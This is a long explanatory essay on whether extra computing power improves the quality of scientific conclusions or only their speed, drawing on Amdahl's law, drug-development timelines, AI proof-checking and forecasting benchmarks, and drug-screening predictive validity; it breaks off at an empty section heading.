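# Does more computing power improve scientific conclusions, or only produce them faster?

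## Speed and quality in research, and how each is measured

Scientists have used electronic computers since the 1940s, when physicists used some of the first machines to simulate nuclear reactions. Researchers in almost every field now use them to simulate physical processes, analyse data, search for promising drugs and materials, and check mathematical proofs. They also use AI models to generate hypotheses and interpret results. Faster computing lets researchers do more of this work in a given time. It is less clear when it also makes their conclusions more accurate, and this varies considerably between sciences.

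It helps to keep two quantities apart. *Throughput* is the number of hypotheses, candidates or experiments that researchers test in a given time. The *quality* of a conclusion is how likely it is to be true and how well it predicts new cases. (Understanding is something else again: engineers may rely on a formula that predicts well long before anyone can explain why it works.)

A sceptic would say that computing speeds up research without improving its quality. A computer that finishes an analysis in a second gives the same answer as one that takes an hour. How far to trust that answer depends on the data, the design of the test and how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with, and a faster processor changes none of these. So researchers reach more conclusions per year, but the same proportion are false. That proportion may even rise, because when tests are quick people try ideas they would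 once have thought too weak to bother with.

The opposing claim is that researchers can use speed to improve quality. Many conclusions are unreliable because researchers ran out of time to use a finer simulation, repeat the run, test the rival explanation or check every step. A faster computer lets them do more of this work in the same time. On this view, faster research is often better research too, since even a crude method can match a cleverer one if it is repeated often enough.

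### Where computing enters the research cycle

Research is a cycle. Someone forms a hypothesis, designs a test, runs it, analyses the result and has others check it, and what they learn informs the next hypothesis.

Researchers use computing differently at each step. To find a hypothesis, they can use programs that search through millions of candidate molecules and rank the few worth making. When they design a test, a simulated trial run shows how many samples the real one will need, and sometimes simulation replaces the physical experiment. They analyze the results with statistical software. At the checking stage, a program can verify each line of a formal proof, and a colleague can rerun the original code.

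AI models can now take part in all five steps. With older software, a person decided what to try and what the output meant. A model that proposes the hypothesis and interprets the result makes some of those decisions, so the quality of its judgement directly affects the quality of the conclusion.

### Three effects of extra computing

The simplest use of more computing power is to run a fixed method faster. The same statistical analysis of the same data gives the same result on any working machine, so the claim that more computing power only produces conclusions faster is most plausible here. Answers with a deadline are an exception, because a forecast of tomorrow's storm is useless if it is finished after the storm has passed.

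More computing can also make a better method practical. A simulation of air or water divides space into cells and treats each cell as uniform. Halving the width of the cells in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the program usually has to take twice as many time steps, so the finer simulation needs about sixteen times the computing. A group that gets a machine sixteen times as fast can therefore get the same answer much sooner or a more accurate one in the same time. More computing also makes the *bootstrap* practical in statistics. An analyst resamples the data at random a thousand times or more and recomputes the result each time to see how much it varies, which hardly anyone would do by hand. If the equations in a simulation are wrong, however, smaller cells only bring the result closer to the solution of those wrong equations.

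The remaining effect is newer. Developers can use computing to train a more capable AI model, and a more capable model can be a better judge. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, measured how much better. They had three leading models of the time write proofs for problems from recent mathematics olympiads, and mathematically trained annotators marked each of 1,860 steps right or wrong. Then they asked 29 models to do the same marking. The weaker ones accepted nearly everything. The published scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months later, caught more than three quarters. Running GPT-4.1 ten times as fast would have produced ten times as many marked proofs, with the same kinds of error still in them. (Computing for training doesn't explain the whole gap. Developers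 also improve their training methods, and GPT-5 works through a problem at length before it answers, which GPT-4.1 does not.)

### A small example, and the statistical terms

Suppose geneticists have the records of a group of patients and want to know which of 200 genes are linked to a disease. Twenty are, but the geneticists don't know which. For each gene they calculate a *correlation*, a number that measures how closely two things move together. It is 1 if more activity in the gene always goes with proportionally worse symptoms, 0 if there is no such pattern, and −1 if more activity always goes with proportionally milder symptoms.

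Even a gene with no link will show some correlation by luck, so the geneticists need a rule for when to take one seriously. That rule is the *significance threshold*. At the common threshold of 5%, a gene with no link still passes one time in twenty, and each such pass is a *false positive*. The *power* of the test is the chance that it detects a link that does exist; let it be 80%. Of the 20 genes with a link, then, 16 pass. Of the 180 without one, 9 pass. The geneticists announce 25 discoveries, of which 16 are true, or 64%. That share is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. (Researchers who test this many hypotheses would normally tighten the threshold. The example leaves it at 5% to keep the arithmetic simple.)

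Here is what happens to the 64% when the geneticists use extra capacity in different ways:

| What the geneticists do | Tests run | Positive results | True ones | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 200 | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Test twice as many genes of the same kind | 400 | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| Repeat each positive test on new patients | 225 | about 13 | about 13 | 97% |
| Pick 50 genes so well that 20 have a link | 50 | about 18 | 16 | 91% |

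Doubling the throughput gives twice as many true discoveries, but each announced discovery is no more likely to be true than before. Repeating the positive tests adds only 25 tests and removes nearly all the false discoveries, though it also loses about three real links that fail the second time.

The third row, however, requires new patients, which a computer can't supply. Rerunning the analysis on the old records would give the same 25 positives every time. In a field that works by simulation, a computer can supply new runs, which remove errors due to chance but not errors in the simulation itself.

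### What the measures of quality miss

The most direct measure is how often predictions come true. It requires outcomes that arrive in reasonable time, and a comparison. Forecasting "no rain" every day in a desert is highly accurate but takes no skill. The olympiad proofs show the same problem. Human markers judged 58% of the steps correct, so a model that accepted every step would be 58% accurate while catching no errors. Pandit and colleagues therefore averaged a model's accuracy on the right steps with its accuracy on the wrong ones. Accepting everything scores 50% on that measure, the same as random guessing.

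When outcomes are slow or hard to observe, scientists often use the *replication rate*, the share of published results that come out the same way when another team repeats the study. Repeating a study can expose results that came from luck or carelessness, but not a mistake that both teams make, such as using a design that confuses cause and effect. A correct result can also fail to replicate. At 80% power, a repeat study misses a real effect one time in five.

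Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of reported findings that are true, is the measure closest to what a reader of a scientific paper wants to know. Nobody can calculate it directly without already knowing which hypotheses are true, so people estimate it from replications or assumptions. It leaves out the discoveries that researchers missed and counts a trivial truth the same as an important one, so a field could get an excellent PPV by testing only what everyone already believes.

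*Calibration* applies to conclusions that come with a probability. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful, especially to anyone who has to act on the forecast, but it doesn't require much knowledge. If it rains on 30% of days somewhere, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

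None of these measures is enough alone, but a claim that computing has "improved" a science should be supported by at least one of them. A count of papers, simulations or candidates measures throughput.

What a research group learns in a year depends on how many experiments it runs, how much it learns from each, and how well it chooses them. (People who forecast AI progress call skill at choosing experiments *research taste*.) In the genetics example, the second row of the table changes only the number of tests. The last row changes the choice of tests, which yields the same 16 links from a quarter as many tests, with far fewer false links. A better statistical method would let the group learn more from the same patients. The sceptical claim is, in effect, that computing affects only the number of experiments. It is wrong wherever a computer helps someone choose better experiments or learn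 more from the data they have, which people can check case by case.

### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) applied the same distinction to minds, well before there were AI models to test it on. Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster than a human "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than a higher clock speed. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Vinge suggested that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

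But Vinge also thought speed mattered. In the same essay, he points out that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, because it tests everything in the real world, while humans can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such simulations even faster to change the world as much as humans had.

A few years later, in an email discussion titled *Genius dogs*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) returned to the example of the dog and proposed, not very seriously, training twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can perform any computation, given enough time. If the poodles' brains were copied into a very fast computer and the right program were on the tape, the dogs could produce work of genius.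 A bored dog would make mistakes, so the output at each step would be whatever most of the dogs chose.

Hal Finney (1997) replied that this assumed the answer. He argued that the intelligence would belong to the program, not the dogs, and that the hard part is writing the program. He also doubted that an average person would ever arrive at general relativity, however long they thought about it. Anders Sandberg (1997) drew a distinction that fits research well, between quantitative intelligence, which is solving many problems in a given period, and qualitative intelligence, which is coming up with good solutions. He held that speeding up a mind increases only the first. In reply, Bostrom (1997) conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent, but held that a person sped up a million times would also qualify if someone had taught them the right algorithm.

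Speed is enough once somebody has the right method, so the dispute is over where the method comes from. Repetition can make the results of a method more reliable. If three voters apply the same method and each independently makes a mistake 5% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But voting only corrects mistakes in carrying out the method. It can't fix a bad method, because every voter follows the same one.

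Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the names now used for this distinction. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo in an online reference work, describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

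### Whether more time lets a thinker correct its mistakes

A good reply to Vinge and Sandberg is that a fast thinker can use the extra time to go back over one problem, look for errors and try another approach, instead of taking on more problems. Speed then leads to better solutions.

With AI models, people can test this, because they can let the same model write out more or less reasoning before it answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the usual finding in a formula:

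Accuracy ≈ *f*(α log *C*<sub>train</sub> + β log *C*<sub>test</sub>)

*C*<sub>train</sub> is the computing used to train the model, *C*<sub>test</sub> is the computing it uses to answer, and α and β are their weights. Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in either kind of computing adds a fixed amount to the sum. If β were half of α, for example, a model with a tenth of the training could catch up by using a hundred times as much computing to answer. Within some range, then, a less capable model can match a more capable one by running longer.

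The formula sets no limit on how much thinking time can help, but real models seem to have one. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, gave two fairly small open models 60 problems from a mathematics competition and varied the length of their reasoning from 500 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The better model's accuracy rose from 28% to 54% by 8,000 tokens, which gives the reply to Vinge some support. But accuracy reached only 56% at 12,000 tokens and then slipped to 55%. In one case the model had the correct answer, 220, but on rechecking it concluded that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198.

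That experiment gives much stronger evidence for the rise than for the fall. On a 60-problem test, a drop of one percentage point is less than one problem. The paper's counts of answers that changed from right to wrong are also far too large to be consistent with such a small drop. On a separate set of 198 science questions, the decline was somewhat clearer, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000. Newer and larger models may level off much later, but the flattening is hard to explain if time alone were enough to keep improving the answers.

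A likely reason is that rereading one's own work helps only if one can recognise a mistake. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, cited in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), found that language models could not reliably correct themselves without some outside signal, and often made their answers worse when they tried. The system in *Thinking Costs Tokens* therefore uses a separate checker, which verifies the arithmetic and the sources of citations without seeing the correct answers. Pandit and colleagues also found that models became better at spotting errors in proofs when they had longer to think. But more time would not change the standards by which a system judges its own work.

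## Estimating how much faster the whole research cycle becomes

A faster computer speeds up only the steps that use it. If a researcher spends three months of a ten-month project on analysis, a computer that does the analysis instantly shortens the project to seven months. Judging a claimed speed-up therefore requires knowing both how much faster the step becomes and how much of the project's time it took up.

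### Amdahl's law

The formula that combines them comes from an argument about hardware. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued that adding processors would help less than enthusiasts hoped, because part of every program has to run one instruction after another. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he put that part at about 40% of the instructions. He thought programmers might halve it but would probably never cut it to a third, so he expected parallel machines to run at most five to seven times as fast as a single processor.

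The same reasoning works for research. Call the time for one full cycle 1. Let *p* be the share of that time spent on the step that the computer accelerates, and let *s* be how many times faster the step becomes. Everything else still takes 1 − *p*. The accelerated step used to take *p* and now takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole cycle, *S*, is the old time divided by the new:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

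In the ten-month project, *p* is 0.3, so even an infinitely fast computer would give an *S* of only 1/0.7, or 1.43. If the computer instead accelerates 90% of the work by a factor of 100, the new time is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original, and *S* is 9.2. Making the computer another ten thousand times faster would raise *S* only to about 10, because the tenth of the work it doesn't accelerate now takes up nearly all the time.

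The formula assumes that people do the same project as before. If they use the extra speed for a finer simulation instead, the project may take just as long. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a team writes one paper while the next experiment runs, faster writing may save no time.

### A field that runs on computers

Research on computer systems, such as networks and databases, should be among the easiest kinds of research to speed up. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used AI models to propose new algorithms, scored each one automatically, usually in a simulator, and fed the scores back for another attempt. In most of their case studies, this process produced an algorithm that matched or beat the best human design within a few hours, for no more than tens of dollars.

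Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 31 PhD students about how they spend their time. Designing the algorithm took 21.5% of their time and evaluating it took 20.1%. The AI method automates both steps, so *p* is about 0.42, and even if both became instant, the whole cycle would be only 1.7 times as fast. Cheng and colleagues say their method does not help with the other stages, which are choosing a problem, building the framework for testing solutions and writing the paper.

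The 1.7 is a ceiling for that tool, and it depends on what students at one American university remembered about their time. Researchers now use AI models to build simulators and draft papers too, which raises *p*. (In AI research itself, the slow step may be waiting for enough computing power to run the experiments.)

### A field that waits for patients

Drug development is at the other extreme. BIO (2021), the American biotechnology trade association, put the average time from the first human trial to approval at 10.5 years. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* divides this period into three phases of trials and a regulatory review. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it on larger groups of patients.

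AI has so far done most for the stage before all this. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a company that reported finding a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, in 18 months, where five or six years would be usual. Taking 5.5 years as the usual figure gives this:

| Stage | Usual time (years) | With faster discovery (years) |
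|---|---|---|
| Discovery of a candidate | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Discovery goes 3.7 times as fast, and the whole programme 1.33 times. If discovery took no time at all, the figure would be 1.52. (The table leaves out the safety tests between finding a candidate and the first human trial, which would lower both numbers.)

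Some of the remaining wait may be avoidable. In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) examined 405 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from first human trial to approval was 8.3 years, and it hardly changed over the decade. But the fastest drug, a lung cancer treatment, took only 984 days. Drugs in the regulator's accelerated approval programme took about three years less than others. The programme lets companies rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before they have shown that patients live longer, so some of the time saved comes from accepting weaker evidence.

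Amdahl's law also leaves out a possible gain in quality. BIO found that only 7.9% of drugs entering phase I were eventually approved. If AI helped companies choose candidates twice as likely to work, the same trials would yield twice as many approved drugs, even though they took just as long. There was little sign of this by July 2026, when Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) noted that no drug discovered by AI had yet won US approval.

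University biomedicine has shorter waits, but more kinds of them. Hebenstreit and colleagues modelled a three-year project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and 3 months of waiting on biology, such as for cells to grow. They estimate that the AI of 2025 doubles the speed of everything except the waiting, which would shorten the project to 19.5 months. A future AI that did the mental work 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast would shorten it to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and waiting would then take up 83% of the project instead of 8%.

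That tenfold figure depends on ethics approval and publication also becoming 100 times as fast. The same paper cites averages of at least 50 days for ethics approval and another 199 days from preprint to journal publication. If those eight months stay fixed, the speed-up falls from ten to about three. This slightly understates the speed-up, since other researchers can read the preprint before the journal publishes it. About half of the eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted found very large speed-ups plausible for ethics approval and for writing papers. Nearly all eight thought the estimates for designing and running experiments were too high.

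Institutions can shorten some of these delays. The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months and breeding the right mice takes many more. He describes a start-up, Capable, that announced it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. AI can sometimes shorten delays too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of software that matches patients to clinical trials, where recruitment is a common cause of delay.

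### Task speed-ups quoted as field speed-ups

The most common mistake in these estimates is to report the speed-up of one task as the speed-up of the whole field. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that runs experiments for remote customers and says it produces publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. The company also reports a twofold improvement in time to publication, from 1.96 years to one. Both figures may be right, but the twofold one is the better measure of how much faster the research went. Faster data alone would not explain even that improvement unless each project needs several rounds of data, because saving three months once in nearly two years is a speed-up of only about 1.15 times.

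Blekhman collects larger estimates. Early users of Kosmos, an AI research system, estimated that it does six months of research in a day. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, described it as doing "a billion years of PhD time" in one year. That is an estimate of the labour it would take to get the same structures by hand, not of how far biology advanced.

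*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) mentions the potential for a "100-fold acceleration in scientific discovery". Amdahl's law gives a quick test of such claims. For research to go 100 times as fast, everything the computer doesn't accelerate must fit into a hundredth of the original time. In a three-year project, that leaves at most eleven days for growing, waiting, reviewing and deciding. Some purely computational projects could meet that limit, but no project that involves breeding mice could.

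The test can't confirm a more modest claim. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) observes that Amdahl's law gives this tenfold speedup if 90% of scientific work is routine and AI makes that part nearly instant. But the 90% is an assumption, so the match is not evidence for the prediction.

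People also confuse throughput with the time a single result takes. One automated chemistry system in Hebenstreit and colleagues' review ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the rate of a chemist working by hand, largely because it handled 16 samples at once. A chemist who needs the result of one experiment before choosing the next would gain much less.

### Waiting for predictions to come true

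When a conclusion is a forecast, researchers can't check it until the outcome is known. A faster computer doesn't shorten the wait to score a forecast of next year's inflation, but it does let researchers make more forecasts at once, so each year of waiting yields more evidence. The evidence grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, because a single event, such as an election, can settle hundreds of questions.

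Developers of AI forecasters use *backtests* to avoid waiting for events to happen. They pick a past date, try to give the model only what people knew by then, and ask it to predict what happened next. They can score the predictions in minutes, but the score means little if the model has access to the answer.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways in which testing forecasters on past questions might mislead. One is the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A 2025 test limited to settled questions can include this one only because the answer is no, since a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another. In a set that a program wrote from news reports, even weak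 classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

Another leak comes from search engines. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked only for pages from before 2020, they got articles about American politics, although the date had no special link with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The remaining source is the model's own training. OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, but when told that its cutoff was November, the model gave the date of a summit in the middle of that month. They acknowledge that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. They did not prove that leaks had inflated any published score.

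El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-limited searches leak later information and how much those leaks can improve a model's forecasts. For 393 settled questions, they asked Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from later, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. They then had a model forecast 93 of the questions and calculated its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and about 0.11 with the leakiest pages. These 93 were questions for which Google had revealed the answer, so the effect across all questions would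 be smaller. In an example from *LEAF* (2026), a single article from the future raised a model's forecast from 0% to 92%.

Testers can remove leaked pages or search an archive that is no longer updated, but they can't easily remove what a model memorised in training. The standard check is to compare its scores on events from before and after its training ended, since a model that has memorised answers should do worse on the later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check doesn't work. They gave five leading models only questions settled after their training, so none could have memorised an answer, and four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. The likely reason is that a model's knowledge of the world is more current just after its training than a year later.

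They also used a simple model of leakage to show why a faint memory of the answer matters. If a model moves its forecast halfway towards the remembered answer, its error halves and its squared error falls by 75%. They recommend comparing the model with one whose training ended earlier, or checking for a sudden drop in its scores exactly at the training cutoff. With these methods, they found one sign of leakage, and nothing significant in five models that the standard check would have flagged as suspicious. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tested recall more directly by giving models only a date. Modern models reproduced economic outcomes that models trained only on older text could not have learned.

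Testers can get a score that is both quick and fair, but it takes extra work, and Paleka and colleagues still recommend live forecasts for any final claim. Even a backtest without leaks can mislead people who try enough methods on it, as investors have found with trading strategies.

### Whether a better reasoner needs fewer experiments

All these estimates treat *p* as fixed, and there is a good argument that it isn't. Much of the time that computers can't shorten is spent on experiments, and someone who reasons better may need fewer of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, make this argument in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start by accepting Amdahl's point. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback,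 replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast makes the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast.

But researchers can change which experiments they need. They may find that old data already contain the answer, think of a quicker test, or run many rough tests at the same time. They can also build something that works whichever of their guesses is right. Such changes can make the speed-up much larger. In the project where *p* is 0.3, if the other 70% is all experiments, instant analysis gives a speed-up of 1.43. If the researchers also need only half the experiments, the speed-up is 2.9, and if they need only a tenth, it is 14.

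Slow steps in research have sometimes been shortened. Systems researchers already replace slow experiments with fast ones when they test algorithms in a simulator. Brown and colleagues describe a cystic fibrosis drug that took 1,043 days from the start of clinical development to approval. The maker's three earlier drugs for the disease had each taken more than 2,000 days. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to experience and less uncertainty about what regulators wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which used improved methods to map most of the genome in its final two years but still took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen.

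Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein arrived at general relativity, his theory of gravity, with hardly any new data. He writes that Einstein "just used the data he already had, more effectively". On this account, Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed room shouldn't be able to tell whether the room is accelerating or the rest of the universe is. He then looked for the simplest equations that fitted this idea and resembled the other laws of physics. He used the known drift in Mercury's orbit only at the end, to check the answer.

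Einstein had quite a lot of evidence to work from. Maxwell's equations summed up decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism. Loránd Eötvös had shown, to better than one part in ten million, that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed, and the closed-room argument depends on this fact. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory didn't fully explain Mercury's orbit.

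Einstein also made mistakes, and data helped him find them. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used an early version of the theory to calculate Mercury's drift and got less than half the right value. He later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. A reader's comment in *Seq Rerun Einstein's Speed* mentions an earlier prediction that he had to correct. In 1911 he had calculated how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and his figure was half what the finished theory gives. Astronomers went to Russia to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914. American Scientist's *Judging Einstein* recounts that war broke out and the Russians detained the German team, while clouds hid the Sun from the Americans, who might otherwise have shown that his prediction was wrong.

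Yudkowsky and Soares say that general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, until the eclipse of 1919, and that the wait held up no real progress. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait was eight years only if counted from his mistaken prediction of 1911. They are largely right about progress, since the theory already explained Mercury's orbit and within weeks Karl Schwarzschild had used it to work out the gravity around a star. But the eclipse did add evidence, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that its measurements were too imprecise and had favoured Einstein "essentially by luck". Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, argues that the astronomers had good reasons for their verdict, and UNLV's *1919 solar eclipse expedition* cites a 2020 reassessment that supports them.

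Nobody has counted how often this kind of reasoning fails. Yudkowsky himself warns that people remember the thinkers who found the right answer first and forget the others. One of the others was Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist who published a rival theory of gravity in 1913. It was simpler than Einstein's, agreed with special relativity and explained why all bodies fall at the same rate. But it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and predicted, incorrectly, that gravity doesn't bend light. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for an equally elegant theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and never found one that worked.

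Physicists could use Mercury's orbit to decide between Einstein's and Nordström's theories of gravity without a new experiment because astronomers had already spent decades recording it. A new drug has no such record. Data on similar drugs can narrow the guesses, but nobody has yet observed what this one does to a patient who takes it for a year.

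## Checking whether the test predicts the real outcome

Drug companies can't try every molecule on patients, so they start with quicker tests. They check whether a molecule sticks to a particular protein, whether it kills cancer cells in a dish, whether it helps sick mice, or how well it scores in a computer program. Companies have made many of these tests far faster, but the speed is useful only if molecules that do well on the test also tend to do well in people. The correlation between a test's score and the real outcome is called the test's *predictive validity*.

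In the University of Oxford's *Better engine, worse compass*, Jack Scannell, who studies the economics of drug research, compares the problem to searching for a small island by speedboat. The crew keeps improving the engine while the compass gets less reliable, but they would reach the island sooner in a slower boat with a better compass.

### A model of the decision

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, worked out how much the compass matters. In their model, each candidate drug has a test score, *Y*, and a true value, *R*, which stands for how well it would do in patients. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures spread. On this scale, about one candidate in 44 scores above 2.)

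The scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ. This is the test's predictive validity. It means that

*R* = ρ*Y* + √(1 − ρ²) × *Z*

where *Z* is a random number, also from a bell curve, that has nothing to do with the test. If ρ is 0.4, a candidate that scores 3 has an expected true value of only 1.2, and *Z* decides the rest.

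The company then sets a threshold, *y*, and develops only the candidates that score at least that much. A candidate is truly good if its true value reaches a second threshold, *r*. The PPV is then the share of the selected candidates that are truly good:

PPV = P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

Higher throughput lets a company set a stricter first threshold. A company that can afford to develop only one candidate can limit its choice to the top hundredth if it tests a hundred, or the top thousandth if it tests a thousand.

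Scannell and Bosley calculated the PPV for ρ from 0 to 0.98 and throughputs of up to ten million candidates. Over much of that range, raising ρ by 0.1 improved the PPV more than testing ten times as many candidates. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 difference in ρ too small to distinguish from noise, but would call a tenfold increase in throughput a big advance. They also found that extra throughput raises the PPV a great deal when ρ is high but hardly at all when ρ is very low, so it makes sense to improve a poor test before speeding it up.

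### The best of a thousand and the best of a million

To see why, suppose a company tests *N* candidates and develops the one with the highest score. Because *Z* is independent of the score, it averages zero for the winner, so the winner's expected true value is ρ times its expected score.

The expected highest score grows very slowly, from 3.24 for a thousand candidates to 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.86 for a million. With a test whose ρ is 0.4, the best of a thousand has an expected true value of 0.4 × 3.24, or 1.3. Testing a million candidates, a thousand times as many, raises that to 0.4 × 4.86, or 1.94. The company could get the same increase from the original thousand candidates by using a test whose ρ is 0.6, because 0.6 × 3.24 is also 1.94.

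The next table gives the chance that the winner is truly good if one candidate in a hundred is. (It assumes that the winner gets the average top score for a screen of that size.)

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 49% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |

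When ρ is 0.1, the company would do little better by testing a million candidates than by picking one at random, which succeeds 1% of the time. When ρ is 0.6, the same increase in throughput more than doubles its chance of success. So the sceptic's view holds for poor tests but not for fairly good ones.

How much a higher ρ helps, compared with testing more candidates, depends on the size of the screen. In a screen of 1,000, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. In a screen of 100,000, it helps considerably more, giving 44% against 34% for the tenfold larger screen. Scannell's example in the Oxford article overstates how many more compounds a less predictive test needs. He supposes that a test with a ρ of 0.9 finds one useful drug per 100 compounds, and says that a test at 0.8 would need 1,000 compounds and one at 0.7 would need 10,000. By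 the best-of-*N* calculation, a company would need only about 250 compounds at 0.8 and 950 at 0.7 to match the expected value of the best of 100 at 0.9.

Scannell and Bosley also assume in their model that the correlation is equally strong at every score, including the highest. Real tests may be less reliable among the highest scores, since a molecule can get an extreme score because of a flaw in the test, and a larger search finds more such molecules. When Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different.

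### Using several tests in a row

Companies rarely rely on one test, but one excellent test can find good candidates more efficiently than a series of mediocre ones. Scannell and Bosley compared the two approaches in a population where one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A perfect test would need ten candidates to find each good one, and a single test with a ρ of 0.9 needs 14. Two tests at 0.7 need 33 and three at 0.6 need 70, because each extra test wrongly rejects some of the good candidates. The single test also has the higher PPV.

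How much a second test adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two tests agree closely with each other but only loosely with the real outcome, the second mostly repeats the first one's errors, and Scannell and Bosley found that adding it can even lower the PPV. Two tests are much more informative if they fail for different reasons, which Scannell calls "uncorrelated wrongness" in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. He says it persuaded him to co-found a company around a compound that had protected nerve cells in mice, rats, pigs and macaques, in conditions as different as a crushed spine and normal ageing, so he has a financial interest in that example. Likewise, agreement between two computer programs is weaker evidence than it looks if they learned from the same data.

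### Why predictive validity is hard to measure

A company can count how many molecules it tests in a day, but it can hardly ever calculate ρ, the correlation between test results and results in patients. It gives patients only the drugs that passed the earlier tests, so it never finds out how many of the rejected ones would have worked. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues write in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of drugs. They estimate that the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters human trials.

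The share of candidates that pass a test does not measure how well the test predicts the real outcome. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, describe a trial that a drug has a 39% chance of passing whatever the trial's predictive validity (ρ), but ρ affects how likely a drug that passes is to succeed in the end.

Scannell and Bosley suggest checking each new test by running it on standard collections of drugs whose effects in people are already known. They also think that experienced scientists often know which of their tests are poor, but Scannell says in the interview that scientists rarely admit this because the company might cancel their project. It is also hard to profit from building a better test, because once a company publishes results that show which protein to target, competitors can develop drugs against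 it without paying for the test.

### Why drug research became more expensive

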